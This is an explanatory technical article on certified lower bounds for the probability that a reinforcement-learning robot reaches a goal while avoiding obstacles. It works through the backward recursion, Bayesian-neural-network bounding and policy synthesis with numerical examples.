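# Using certified reachability bounds to synthesise safer reinforcement learning policies

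## What is a certified reachability bound?

A certified reachability bound is a proved lower limit on the probability that a controlled system reaches a goal without first entering an unsafe state. A bound of 0.9 for a warehouse robot means that, if the proof's assumptions hold, the robot arrives safely with probability at least 0.9. Engineers can use the bound to check a finished controller, or they can try to raise it while searching for a better one. The idea comes from control theory and formal verification, the branch of computer science that mathematically proves properties of programs and machines. It matters for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns how to act by trial and error, because tests can miss rare failures. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, call the lack of rigorous guarantees for neural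 network controllers a major barrier to deployment in safety-critical domains.

### A robot, an obstacle and a model

*Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2023) uses as its main test problem a simulated point-mass robot that slides across a flat floor towards a goal region, with an obstacle in the way. The robot's *state* is four numbers, two for position and two for velocity. Its *action* at each time step is a pair of forces, one along each axis of the floor, each between −1 and 1. A *policy*, which some papers call a strategy or a controller, is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, and possibly at each time step.

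A *dynamics model* describes how the next state depends on the current state, the action and chance. The effect of chance, such as a gust or an uneven patch of floor, is called *noise*. Without noise, and with the mass and friction that Wicker and colleagues chose, the robot keeps 93% of its velocity at each step and gains 0.07 times the force. A robot that approaches the obstacle at speed 0.5 therefore needs about six steps of full braking to stop, and meanwhile travels more than half a unit of distance. Close to the obstacle, it may have no good action left. Safety is therefore a property of whole runs. Marzari and colleagues make the same point about neural network policies, which can withstand small disturbances at every single step and still fail as errors build up over many steps.

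In model-based reinforcement learning, the learner fits a dynamics model to data and uses it to work out a policy. Wicker and colleagues began by taking random actions and recording the results. They fitted a model to these data, adjusted the policy to score well under the model's predictions, ran the new policy to collect more data, and repeated the process. Their simplest obstacle layout took 15 rounds of 20 runs each, far fewer than methods without a model typically need.

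### The reach-avoid specification

A *reach-avoid specification* requires a run to enter a goal set $G$ within $N$ time steps without first entering an unsafe set. Let $S$ be the set of safe states outside $G$. A run satisfies the specification if its state is in $G$ at some step $k \le N$ and in $S$ at every step before $k$. The *satisfaction probability* $P(\pi)$ is the probability that a run under policy $\pi$ from a given starting state satisfies the specification.

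Under this definition, nothing after the first visit to the goal counts, so a robot that touches the goal and then rolls into a wall has succeeded. Only the states at the time steps count, so a fast robot could in principle pass through a thin obstacle between two steps without failing. A robot that never hits anything but runs out of time before reaching the goal has failed. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) observe in *CORE-RL*, a method for testing policies whose inner workings the tester cannot see, that a policy can avoid every safety violation by ending each run at once, which makes it safe but useless. This is a good reason to put reaching and avoiding into one requirement.

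### Working backwards from the deadline

If the transition probabilities are known, a backward calculation gives $P(\pi)$ exactly. Let $V_k(x)$ be the probability of satisfying the specification from state $x$ when the clock stands at step $k$. At the deadline only the goal counts, so $V_N(x)$ is 1 on the goal and 0 everywhere else. At earlier steps,

$$
V_k(x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x\in G,\\[2pt] \mathbb{E}\big[V_{k+1}(x_{k+1})\mid x_k=x,\ \text{action } \pi_k(x)\big] & \text{if } x\in S,\\[2pt] 0 & \text{if } x \text{ is unsafe.}\end{cases}
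$$

The middle line averages the chance of success from each possible next state, weighted by the probability of moving to that state. After $N$ such steps, $V_0$ at the starting state equals $P(\pi)$.

A chain with three states illustrates the calculation. The robot is on its approach, in the goal or in the obstacle. Under a fast policy, each step from the approach leads to the goal with probability 0.6, leaves the robot on its approach with probability 0.3 and ends in the obstacle with probability 0.1. With $N=3$, the value on the approach is $V_3=0$, because no steps remain. One step earlier, $V_2=0.6\times 1+0.3\times 0+0.1\times 0=0.6$. Then $V_1=0.6+0.3\times 0.6=0.78$, and $V_0=0.6+0.3\times 0.78=0.834$. The probabilities of reaching the goal at the first, second and third steps are 0.6, 0.18 and 0.054, which also add up to 0.834.

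Now compare a cautious policy that moves more slowly and keeps further from the obstacle.

| | Fast policy | Cautious policy |
|---|---|---|
| Goal at the next step | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Still on the approach | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| Obstacle at the next step | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Success within 3 steps | 0.834 | 0.643 |
| Collision within 3 steps | 0.139 | 0.043 |
| Out of time after 3 steps | 0.027 | 0.314 |
| Success within 10 steps | 0.857 | 0.918 |

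With three steps allowed, the fast policy is more likely to satisfy the specification than the slower one, even though it collides more than three times as often. With ten steps, the slower policy is more likely to satisfy it. The specification treats a late arrival and a crash as equal failures, so whoever sets $N$ also decides, perhaps without noticing, how much collision risk to accept for a quicker arrival.

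The recursion goes back to *Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Abate, Prandini and colleagues, 2008), which built on an earlier conference paper, *Reachability Analysis for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Amin, Abate and colleagues). A stochastic hybrid system mixes continuous quantities, such as a room's temperature, with discrete ones, such as which heater is on. Abate and colleagues wanted to compute the probability that the state stays inside a safe set for the whole period. In their case study, a controller has to keep several rooms within a temperature range but can heat only one at a time. They gave one backward recursion for the probability of staying inside the set and another for the probability of leaving it, and proved that the two probabilities always add up to 1. The recursion for leaving has the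 same form as the one above, with the unsafe set in place of the goal.

Reach-avoid problems also distinguish safe states from target states, because a state can be safe without being a success. *Verification of discrete time stochastic hybrid systems* (2010) treated this problem, and Držajić, Kariotoglou and colleagues, in *Semidefinite Programming for Stochastic Reach-Avoid*, write out its recursion with separate target and safe sets. Their recursion also picks the best action at each step, so it finds a policy instead of checking a given one. Summers, Kamgarpour and Lygeros (2011), in *A stochastic reach-avoid problem with random obstacles*, applied the same backward approach to random obstacles.

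### Why a high reward is not enough

Reinforcement learning usually aims for a high expected return, which is the total reward of a run averaged over many runs. That average does not determine $P(\pi)$. Suppose a short route past the obstacle succeeds nine times in ten, returning 10 when it succeeds and 0 when the robot crashes, while a longer route returns 9 every time. Both have an expected return of 9, but their satisfaction probabilities are 0.9 and 1. If a successful short trip returned slightly more than 10, a learner that maximises the average would choose the riskier route. Wicker and colleagues trained their initial policies on a common type of reward, the distance moved towards the goal minus a penalty for being near obstacles. Such a reward gives a lower score to a route that cuts through an obstacle but does not rule it out.

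A policy's expected return equals its probability of satisfying the specification if each run earns 1 for satisfying it and 0 otherwise. In *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026) point this out for the case of reaching a target. In their example, a robot has to take five steps without slipping. If it slips with probability $p$ at each step, both its expected return and its chance of success are $(1-p)^5$, or 0.59 for $p=0.1$. The two are no longer equal if the designer discounts later rewards, as is standard, because a late success then earns less than an early one. Even without discounting, someone still has to determine the expected return.

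### Simulation, statistics and proof

We can estimate $P(\pi)$, the probability that a policy $\pi$ succeeds, by running the policy many times and counting the successes. If 417 of 500 runs of the fast policy succeed, its *success rate* is 0.834. This estimate can be higher or lower than the true probability. For example, a policy with $P(\pi)=0.8$ has about a one in nine chance of succeeding in all of ten runs, which would give a success rate of 1.0.

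A *statistical confidence bound* allows for luck of this kind. For 417 successes in 500 independent runs, the Clopper–Pearson method, which uses the binomial distribution directly, gives a lower bound of about 0.80 at 95% confidence. The 95% describes the procedure. If someone repeated the experiment many times, at least 95% of the resulting bounds would lie at or below $P(\pi)$. The rest could be too high, and there is no way to tell from a single experiment whether its bound is one of them.

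Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, reviewed software that estimates probabilities from random runs and found that many tools produce wrong intervals more often than their stated confidence allows. The textbook interval, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$ for a success rate $\hat p$ in $n$ runs, shrinks to the single point 1 after ten successes in ten runs. The Wilson interval is much better. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a paper on generating robot policies automatically, gives it as 0.72 to 1.00 for the same result. Budde and colleagues still class it as unsound, because its coverage reaches the stated level only on average over possible values of $P(\pi)$ and can fall below it for particular values. They recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval, which starts slightly lower here, at 0.69.

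Sound statistical bounds require many test runs when failures must be rare. Showing with 95% confidence that a policy succeeds at least 99% of the time takes 299 runs without a failure, and showing 99.9% takes 2,995. The tester does not need access to the policy's inner workings, so GS and colleagues use Clopper–Pearson bounds to let a buyer assess a policy whose details the vendor will not disclose. Their guarantee requires independent runs under the same conditions, so it covers only the starting states and disturbances that the test drew from.

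A *certified lower bound* $L(\pi)$ is a number proven to be no greater than $P(\pi)$ under stated assumptions about the system. For the fast policy, we might know only that each step from the approach reaches the goal with probability at least 0.55 and stays on the approach with probability at least 0.25. In the worst case, the remaining 0.20 all goes to the obstacle. The same recursion then gives 0.55, 0.6875 and finally 0.722. So $L(\pi)=0.722$ is a lower bound for every chain within those limits, including the true one, where $P(\pi)=0.834$. The difference $P(\pi)-L(\pi)$, here 0.112, is the *gap*. The calculation uses no sampled runs, so the bound needs no allowance for an unlucky sample.

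A low certified bound is weak evidence against a policy. Zero is a valid lower bound for every policy, and a crude proof method may give a bound of only 0.3 when the true probability is 0.99. A high bound is guaranteed only if its assumptions hold. If floor wax has cut the real chance of reaching the goal below 0.55, the bound of 0.722 no longer applies, whereas test runs on the waxed floor would have shown the change. Whether a certified bound or one based on test runs deserves more trust depends on whether the dynamics model or the test conditions better match the place where the robot will work.

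### When the model is a Bayesian neural network

When a robot learns a model of its dynamics from data, the model is uncertain. An ordinary neural network has a single set of weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so it gives a single prediction for each state and action, however little nearby data it was trained on. A *Bayesian neural network* (BNN) has a probability distribution over its weights. Training uses Bayes' rule to update a prior distribution into a *posterior*, which gives more probability to weights that fit the data. The likely weights tend to give similar predictions where data are plentiful and more varied ones where data are scarce. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2021) note in *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks* that such a model can represent both partial knowledge of a system and the system's own randomness. They write the next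 state as $f^w(x,u)+v$, where $f^w$ is the network with weights $w$, $x$ is the state, $u$ is the action and $v$ is Gaussian noise. Uncertainty about $w$ represents partial knowledge, which more data can improve, while $v$ represents disturbances that would remain even if the weights were known perfectly.

To predict one step ahead, the model averages over both. If the posterior gives probability 0.8 to weights under which the robot reaches the goal with probability 0.9, and 0.2 to weights under which it does so with probability 0.4, the combined probability is $0.8\times 0.9+0.2\times 0.4=0.8$. In general the density of the next state $x'$ is

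$$
p(x'\mid x,u)=\int \mathcal{N}\big(x';\,f^w(x,u),\,\sigma^2 I\big)\,p(w\mid \mathcal{D})\,dw,
$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is the Gaussian density of the noise, with variance $\sigma^2$ in each dimension, and $p(w\mid\mathcal{D})$ is the posterior given the data $\mathcal{D}$. Wicker and colleagues take this average afresh at every time step, as if the robot drew new weights each time. The next state then depends only on the present state and action, which the backward recursion requires.

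The recursion stays correct for such a model, but nobody can compute it exactly. Even without a neural network, the robot's position and velocity vary continuously, so each $V_k$ is a function with a value at infinitely many points, whereas the three-state chain needed one number per step. *Probabilistic Reachability and Invariance Computation of Stochastic Systems using Linear Programming* (2022) notes that an exact formula typically does not exist for nonlinear stochastic systems. A BNN adds the integral over weights. The network that Wicker and colleagues used for the robot has six inputs, 50 hidden units and four outputs, which gives 554 weights and biases. The integral runs over all of them through a nonlinear function, and its result goes into another integral of the same kind, and so on back to step 0. The posterior has no exact formula either, so in practice a computer approximates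 it, and any bound holds for that approximate posterior.

A lower bound is much easier to compute than an exact solution. The recursion only takes averages, and an average cannot rise when the numbers in it fall. Replacing $V_{k+1}$ in the recursion with a simpler function $K_{k+1}$ that never exceeds it therefore gives a result that never exceeds $V_k$. Each step may lose some accuracy, but the result remains a lower bound. A lower bound on $V_0$ is also a lower bound on the satisfaction probability, as *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025) observes. Wicker and colleagues build such functions by dividing the state space into small cells and giving each cell a single number that is no greater than $V_k$ at any point inside it.

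## How is the bound computed for a fixed policy?

Wicker and colleagues run the backward recursion on cells instead of single states. Let $K_k(q)$ be the bound for cell $q$ at step $k$. At the deadline, it is 1 if the whole cell lies inside the goal and 0 otherwise. At every earlier step, they find model weights that, under the fixed policy, are sure to take the robot from anywhere in the cell to cells that already have a high bound, and they add up the probability of those weights. They count the remaining probability as failure.

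### One cell, one step back

Suppose $K_{k+1}$ is already known for every cell. For a safe cell $q$ outside the goal, the algorithm works as follows.

1. Find the highest value of $K_{k+1}$ among the cells close to $q$, and use it as a threshold $v_1$.
2. Cut the noise down to a box that holds each coordinate of the noise with probability $\eta$.
3. Draw a set of network weights at random from the posterior, and widen each weight into a small interval. The result is a *weight box*.
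4. Pass the cell, the policy's actions in it and the weight box through the network together, and add the noise box. This gives a box that contains every possible next state.
5. Accept the weight box if every cell that the next-state box touches has a bound of at least $v_1$. Otherwise discard it.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 a fixed number of times.

The new bound for the cell is

$$
K_k(q)=v_1\cdot\eta^{\,n}\cdot P(\text{accepted boxes}),
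$$

where $n$ is the number of state coordinates and the last factor is the posterior probability of all the accepted weight boxes taken together. Unsafe states have the value 0, so a next-state box that touches an obstacle fails the test whenever $v_1$ is above 0.

Step 2 is necessary because Gaussian noise has no largest value. Without a cutoff, every state, including obstacles, would be a possible next state, and no weight box would pass. Wicker and colleagues set $\eta=0.99$, which keeps the noise within about 2.58 standard deviations in each coordinate. The noise is independent across coordinates, so it stays within this range in all four coordinates of the robot's state with probability $0.99^4\approx 0.961$. The other 3.9% counts as failure, although many of those larger disturbances would do no harm.

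The algorithm uses the policy in step 4. If the policy is a table with one action per cell, the algorithm passes on that action. A neural network policy can give different actions at different points in the cell, so the algorithm first computes a range that contains all of them.

### Passing boxes through a network

Step 4 uses *bound propagation*, which takes a set of inputs through a neural network and returns a set guaranteed to contain every output. The simplest version, *interval bound propagation*, replaces every number in the network with an interval. Researchers had already used it for ordinary networks, whose weights are fixed, and *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) extended it to networks whose weights vary as well as their inputs.

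Each layer of a network multiplies inputs by weights, adds up the products with a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function. When an input and a weight each range over an interval, the smallest and largest products each occur at one of the four combinations of endpoints. Suppose an input lies between 0.4 and 0.5 and its weight between −0.2 and 0.1. The four products are −0.08, −0.10, 0.04 and 0.05, so the product lies between −0.10 and 0.05. Adding a bias between 0.30 and 0.32 gives a range of 0.20 to 0.37. The usual activation functions never decrease, so applying them to the two endpoints gives the output range. For the sigmoid function, which the robot's model uses, this is 0.550 to 0.591. The next layer takes this interval as its input, and so on to the network's output. The calculation takes about as much computation as four ordinary evaluations of the network.

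The resulting box contains every possible output, but usually also values that can't occur, because interval arithmetic treats each number as if it could vary independently of the others. For example, if one hidden unit computes $x$ and another computes $-x$, their sum is always zero. But if $x$ is between 0.4 and 0.5, adding the intervals gives a range of −0.1 to 0.1. These errors carry over from layer to layer.

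*Linear bound propagation* keeps more of the dependence. It bounds each layer's output between two linear functions of its inputs, while the interval method uses two constants. In the 2020 paper, Wicker and colleagues compared the two on a network that advises pilots how to avoid a collision. For one property, the interval method certified a probability of 0.970 in 117 seconds and the linear method 0.987 in 628 seconds. For another, they certified 0.974 and 0.980, and the linear method again took about five times as long. The reach-avoid calculation repeats this step for every cell, time step and weight box, which makes the faster interval method appealing.

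### Adding up the weight boxes

If the posterior is Gaussian and the weights are independent, the probability of a weight box has an exact formula. Let the interval for weight $j$ run from $l_j$ to $u_j$, and let the weight have mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $s_j$. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution,

$$
P(\text{box})=\prod_{j}\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{u_j-\mu_j}{s_j}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{l_j-\mu_j}{s_j}\right)\right].
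$$

The product has one factor for every weight, so even a wide box can hold very little of the posterior probability. For a network of the size used for the robot, with 554 weights and biases, a box centred on the posterior mean that extends two standard deviations either side contains each weight with probability 0.954, but all 554 together with probability only about $6\times10^{-12}$. At three standard deviations the box holds 22% of the posterior, and it takes about 3.7 to reach 90%. Wider boxes hold more probability, but they also spread the predicted next states more widely and so fail the test more often. Wicker and colleagues saw both effects in their 2021 experiments with a simulated car. More boxes and wider ones raised the bound, though the researchers warn that too wide a margin can lower it.

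The algorithm must make the accepted boxes disjoint before adding up their probabilities, or the sum would count some weights twice. Suppose two boxes each have probability 0.6 and share a region of probability 0.4. Their probabilities add up to 1.2, which is greater than 1, while the region they cover together has probability 0.8. Replacing the pair with the smallest box around both would not be safe, because that box has unchecked corners. Wicker, Patane and colleagues, in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, give an alternative for boxes that overlap, the Bonferroni bound, which adds up the probabilities and subtracts that of every pairwise overlap. In the example this gives $1.2-0.4=0.8$. With more than two boxes, the result may be too low but never too high.

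Wicker and colleagues trained the robot's main model by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which represents the posterior by a finite list of sampled weight vectors rather than a Gaussian formula. Each weight box is therefore a single point, and its probability is that of the one sample. With 500 equally likely samples, as in the simplest obstacle layout, each accepted sample contributes 0.002, and a run that checks only half of them can reach at most 0.5. Wicker and colleagues also found that, for a collision-avoidance network, a single well-chosen box around a sample from a Gaussian posterior could certify a probability of 0.8, while the sampled posterior needed far more samples.

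### Why the result is a lower bound

In Theorem 1, Wicker and colleagues prove that $K_k(q)$ never exceeds the true value $V_k(x)$ at any state $x$ in cell $q$, working backwards from the deadline. At step $N$, both functions are 1 on goal cells and $K_N$ is 0 everywhere else, so the claim holds. Suppose it also holds at step $k+1$, and take any state $x$ in a safe cell $q$. The true value $V_k(x)$ is the average of $V_{k+1}$ over all weights and all noise. Three changes turn this average into $K_k(q)$, and none can raise it.

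First drop all noise outside the noise box. Values are never negative, so leaving some out cannot increase an average. Within the box, which has probability $\eta^n$, replace the value by the lowest one that any noise $\gamma$ in the box could produce. Then drop all weights outside the accepted boxes, a set written $\bar H$ here. For the weights that remain, every possible next state lies in a cell whose bound is at least $v_1$, and by assumption the true value there is at least as high. In symbols,

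$$
V_k(x)\;\ge\;\eta^{n}\int \min_{\gamma} V_{k+1}\big(f^w(x,\pi_k(x))+\gamma\big)\,p(w\mid\mathcal D)\,dw\;\ge\;\eta^{n}\int_{\bar H} v_1\,p(w\mid\mathcal D)\,dw\;=\;K_k(q).
$$

The right-hand side no longer depends on $x$, so the bound holds for the whole cell. The argument also works for any threshold and any choice of weight boxes, so a poor choice lowers the bound but does not invalidate it.

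The theorem covers a more general version with several thresholds. This version groups weights by the values of their predicted next cells and assigns each group the lowest value in its range. It also requires that no weight belong to two groups, for the same reason that boxes must not overlap. Otherwise, a weight whose predicted cells all have a value exactly on a threshold could count both above and below it.

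### Two steps, and a ceiling

Consider a cell next to the goal, and suppose the accepted weight boxes hold 90% of the posterior and lead only to goal cells. The threshold is 1, so

$$
K_{N-1}=1\times0.99^4\times0.9\approx0.865.
$$

Suppose a cell one step further back leads in the same way to cells with a bound of 0.865, again for 90% of the posterior. Its bound is $0.865\times0.961\times0.9\approx0.747$. Each such step lowers the bound by 13.5%, so after ten steps it would be 0.23, even if the policy is no more dangerous from the more distant cells.

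Even with perfect knowledge of the weights, part of this loss would remain. The accepted probability is at most 1, so each step back multiplies the bound by at most $\eta^n$. A cell from which the robot needs at least $m$ steps to reach the goal therefore has a bound no higher than

$$
\eta^{\,nm}.
$$

With $\eta=0.99$ and four coordinates, the certificate cannot exceed $0.99^{40}\approx0.67$ over ten steps or $0.37$ over 25 steps, even for a policy that always succeeds.

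The choice of $\eta$ sets the ceiling. A larger $\eta$ raises it while widening the noise box only slightly, because Gaussian tails decay quickly. At $\eta=0.999$ the box is 28% wider in each coordinate, and the ceiling for ten steps rises from 0.67 to 0.96. A wider box touches more cells, so the smaller value may still give the better bound close to an obstacle.

Some published results do not fit the formula with $\eta=0.99$. For a policy optimised to raise the bound, Wicker and colleagues report an average bound of 0.789 over all cells of the simplest layout, with a bound above zero in 80.8% of them. The certified cells therefore average about 0.98, while the formula caps cells outside the goal at 0.961. Goal cells have the value 1, but to account for this average they would have to make up about 40% of the certified cells, even if all the others were one step from the goal. The 2021 paper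 has a similar case, an average of 0.971 for an optimised hovercraft policy. It seems more likely that the experiments did not apply the noise factor exactly as printed. If they left it out but kept the noise box, the reported numbers are bounds for a robot whose noise never leaves that box.

### Where the gap comes from

In their 2021 experiments, Wicker and colleagues compared the certified bound with the success rate in 100 simulated runs of the learned model, for starting states near the goal. The point-mass robot succeeded in 74% of runs, against an average certified bound of 0.44. A car in a zigzag course and a hovercraft both succeeded every time, with bounds of 0.79 and 0.67. Even this close to the goal, the bound was roughly 0.2 to 0.3 below the simulated success rate. In a layout with an obstacle between the robot and the goal, the bound was 0 directly behind the obstacle, although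 simulated runs from there reached the goal safely.

Cell size accounts for part of this. The robot's cells are 0.02 wide in each position coordinate and 0.08 wide in each velocity coordinate, and in one step the robot moves by 0.35 times its velocity. Two robots that start in the same cell can therefore land $0.02+0.35\times0.08=0.048$ apart along each axis. Even with no noise and a perfect model, the next-state box is 2.4 cells long along each axis and touches at least nine cells. The true recursion averages over the places where the robot may arrive, whereas the algorithm tests the worst of them. If all the widths were halved, the box would still touch at least nine cells, but they would be closer together and their bounds would differ less. Halving the widths would also multiply the number of cells, which makes the method hard to use for systems with many state variables.

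Large cells can also loosen the bound, because a weight vector counts only if it works for every state in the cell. Suppose half of the weight vectors, by posterior probability, fail only at the left edge of a cell and the other half fail only at the right edge. Every state in the cell then has at least an even chance of a good next step, but no weight vector works for the whole cell, so the bound is 0.

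Using a single threshold also loosens the bound. Suppose half the posterior leads to cells with a bound of 0.9 and the other half to cells with a bound of 0.5. Ignoring noise, the average is 0.7. A threshold of 0.5 includes the whole posterior but treats every cell's bound as 0.5, so the result is 0.5. A threshold of 0.9 includes only half the posterior, which gives 0.45. Using both thresholds gives 0.7. More thresholds do not always help, though, because under the general definition a weight whose possible next cells lie on both sides of a threshold belongs to neither group and contributes nothing.

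As a rule of thumb, Wicker and colleagues set the threshold to the best bound within a fixed distance of the cell. That distance has to suit the robot's speed. At a speed of 0.5, the robot covers 0.175 in a step, or almost nine cells. If no certified cell lies within the chosen distance, the threshold and the bound are both 0. If the distance is too large, the threshold may be a value that the robot cannot attain in one step, in which case every weight box fails.

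The bound leaves out any posterior probability that the boxes don't cover, even when the weights there are safe. In the 2020 paper, Wicker and colleagues certified image classifiers with two hidden layers of 512 neurons each, and their bound came within 5% of an estimate from 500 sampled networks. That is a good result for a single prediction, but a 5% loss at each of ten consecutive steps would multiply the bound by $0.95^{10}\approx0.60$.

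The last source of error is the network calculation, which returns a box larger than the true set of outputs. If the extra part of the box touches an obstacle, the algorithm rejects weights that would never have caused a collision. No existing method for Bayesian neural networks removes this error entirely, and it tends to grow with the number of layers.

### What happens with deeper models

Wicker and colleagues tested the effect of network depth by learning the robot's dynamics with networks of one, two and three hidden layers, each with 12 neurons. They kept the training procedure, the cells and the number of posterior samples the same, and computed bounds over half of the state space.

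| Dynamics model | Average certified bound |
|---|---|
| One layer | 0.811 |
| Two layers | 0.763 |
| Three layers | 0.621 |
| Three layers, more posterior samples | 0.867 |

The three models fitted the data about equally well, and the policies learned with them looked much alike. In the first three rows, the bounds drop for the deeper models. In the last row, which used more samples in the certification, the three-layer model overtook the one-layer model, and many cells that had a bound of 0 rose above 0.6. The runtime went up by half. Extra samples do not tighten the network calculation for any one weight box, so much of the earlier drop must have come from posterior probability that the algorithm had not yet covered. Wicker and colleagues do not report the one-layer model with the larger number of samples, so the experiment does not show how much of the depth penalty remains once the posterior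 is well covered.

It makes sense to rerun the certification with more samples and see whether the bound changes before rejecting a policy because its bound is low.

### Later bounding methods

*Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2024) improves the step that takes a single cell through the network by letting the weight boxes grow. The simpler of its two algorithms checks a small box around a sampled weight vector, then doubles, triples and keeps increasing the box's original width until the check fails. It adds the last box that passed to the total. The second algorithm also uses the gradient of the network's output to stretch the box further along weights that do not push the output towards the unsafe side. On standard image-recognition tests, the resulting bounds were up to 40% tighter than with boxes of fixed size.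 Growing boxes capture posterior probability that fixed boxes miss, and could replace them in step 3 without any change to Theorem 1. They would not help with a posterior made of separate samples, because there is no probability between the samples to capture.

*BNN-DP* (Adams, Patanè and colleagues, 2023) treats the layers of the network like time steps and works backwards from the output, without using weight boxes. For a fixed input to a layer with Gaussian weights, the weighted sums are also Gaussian, with a mean and variance that are easy to calculate. The method averages over one layer's weights at a time, bounds the result above and below with piecewise linear functions, and moves to the layer before. The final bound covers the whole Gaussian posterior, so it doesn't need to allow for missed probability.

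Adams and colleagues compared BNN-DP with an earlier method by Berrada and colleagues, which ignores weights beyond a chosen number of standard deviations. For a network with two hidden layers of 48 neurons, a cutoff of three standard deviations already discards 99.9% of the posterior. On data from a simulated robot arm, BNN-DP bounded the average prediction of a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons within a range 0.07 wide, compared with 10.8 for the earlier method. BNN-DP still gave loose bounds for deeper networks. With three hidden layers of 256 neurons, its range was 69 wide, too wide to be useful for steering a robot.

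BNN-DP as published bounds the average output of a network, which is not enough for a reach-avoid specification. If a robot passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time, its average position may lie inside the obstacle even though it never crashes. Wicker and colleagues describe the method as limited to questions about the average, but its central theorem applies to the average of any well-behaved function of the output. If that function were $K_{k+1}$, averaged over the noise, the method would bound the quantity needed for the backward recursion, and the threshold, the noise cut and the weight boxes would be unnecessary. This would still require tight linear bounds for a function that jumps at the edge of every cell, and Adams and colleagues tested the method only on regression and image classification.

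## How does certifying a policy differ from synthesising a better one?

Certification takes a finished policy $\pi$ and returns its bound $L(\pi)$. Synthesis searches for the policy with the highest $L(\pi)$, or for any policy whose $L(\pi)$ exceeds a required level. Both use the same bounding calculation, but synthesis adds the risk of choosing a less safe policy because its bound is higher.

### From checking to searching

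Suppose that, in one cell at one time step, the robot can steer left, go straight or steer right, and the recursion gives these actions bounds of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. If the policy under test goes straight, certification records 0.6. Synthesis changes the action to steering left and records 0.9. *Efficiency through Uncertainty* (2019), a paper on systems that mix continuous and discrete quantities, also covers the pessimistic case. Recording the lowest value, here 0.2, gives a bound that holds whatever the robot does.

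In their 2021 paper, Wicker and colleagues define synthesis as finding any policy with $P(\pi)>1-\delta$ from a given starting state, for a given tolerance $\delta$. In the 2023 version, they look for the policy with the highest $P(\pi)$. Because $P(\pi)$ cannot be computed exactly, the search in both papers raises $L(\pi)$ instead.

This substitution is safe when the goal is to exceed a threshold, because $L(\pi)>1-\delta$ implies $P(\pi)>1-\delta$. If no policy's bound exceeds the threshold, some policy may still meet the requirement without the method being able to prove it. When the goal is to maximise $P$, the substitution is only an approximation, since the policy with the highest $L$ need not have the highest $P$. Wicker and colleagues do not claim global optimality. They guarantee only that the new policy's true probability is at least as high as its own new bound.

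### The max-cert policy

Write $L_x(\pi)$ for the bound from starting state $x$. Wicker and colleagues call a policy *maximally certified*, or *max-cert*, if no other policy has a higher bound from any starting state:

$$
L_x(\pi_{\text{cert}})=\sup_{\pi}L_x(\pi)\quad\text{for every } x\in G\cup S.
$$

Whether a policy is max-cert depends on the bounding method as well as on the robot. A finer grid or a larger noise box changes $L$, and may change which policy has the highest value. If the method is so crude that it returns 0 outside the goal for every policy, then every policy is max-cert.

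One policy can be the best from every starting state because a table of actions has a separate entry for each cell and time step, so a better action in one cell never forces a worse one elsewhere. An *interval Markov decision process* (IMDP) is a model with finitely many states, usually one per cell, whose transition probabilities may lie anywhere within given intervals. For IMDPs, Dutreix, Huh and Coogan (2020) prove in *Abstraction-based Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Omega-Regular Objectives* that a single policy attains the highest lower bound from all initial states at once. Such a policy also has the highest average bound, however one weights the starting states.

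A neural network policy uses the same weights in every cell, so improving it in one place can make it worse in another. Suppose one setting of the weights gives a bound of 0.9 when the robot starts on the left and 0.2 when it starts on the right, while another gives 0.6 from both sides. For a robot that always starts on the left, the first setting has the better bound. Averaged over the two sides, the second is better, at 0.60 against 0.55. If these are the only settings available, neither is max-cert, because neither has the better bound from both sides. Wicker and colleagues argue that a max-cert policy exists because the set of allowed actions is compact (closed and bounded). This argument suits a policy stored as a table, but it does not guarantee that one small network can have the best bound everywhere.

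The objective should therefore depend on where the robot will start. *DARSY* (Badings, Gracia and colleagues, 2026), a software tool that builds an IMDP from simulated transitions, searches for the policy with the highest bound from one chosen initial state. Wicker and colleagues report the average bound over all cells, which can rise even if the bound at the robot's usual starting point falls. Requiring a high bound from every state is usually too strict, since no policy can keep a robot safe if it starts at full speed right next to an obstacle.

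### A better guarantee for a less safe policy

Suppose policy A succeeds with probability 0.95 but has a certified lower bound of 0.40, while policy B succeeds with probability 0.90 and has a bound of 0.85. A search for the highest bound selects B, which has a stronger guarantee but fails twice as often as A (10% rather than 5%).

The noise cutoff in Wicker and colleagues' method could produce such a pair, because it lowers the highest possible bound with every step. If A takes a 20-step detour well away from the obstacle and B takes a four-step shortcut close to it, A is safer, but its bound cannot exceed $0.99^{4\times20}\approx0.45$, while B's can be as high as 0.85.

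B may still be the right choice, because an operator who has to prove a success probability of at least 0.8 cannot use A, however good it is. If a guarantee of 0.4 is enough, both policies qualify, and the operator can choose between them on other evidence. A would almost certainly do better in 500 runs of each policy in an accurate simulator. This is a good reason to define synthesis with a threshold, since once a policy has the guarantee the application needs, raising the bound further may not justify a loss in actual performance.

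### How much safety can the search give up?

Let $\pi^*$ be the policy with the highest true probability among those that the search considers, and let $\pi_{\text{cert}}$ be the one with the highest bound, both for the same starting state. Then

$$
P(\pi_{\text{cert}})\;\ge\;L(\pi_{\text{cert}})\;\ge\;L(\pi^*)\;=\;P(\pi^*)-\text{gap}(\pi^*).
$$

The first inequality holds because $L$ is a lower bound, and the second because $\pi_{\text{cert}}$ has the highest bound. The equality is the definition of the gap. So choosing $\pi_{\text{cert}}$ instead of $\pi^*$ lowers the true probability by at most $\text{gap}(\pi^*)$. If A is the best policy in the example, this limit is 0.55, far more than the actual loss of 0.05.

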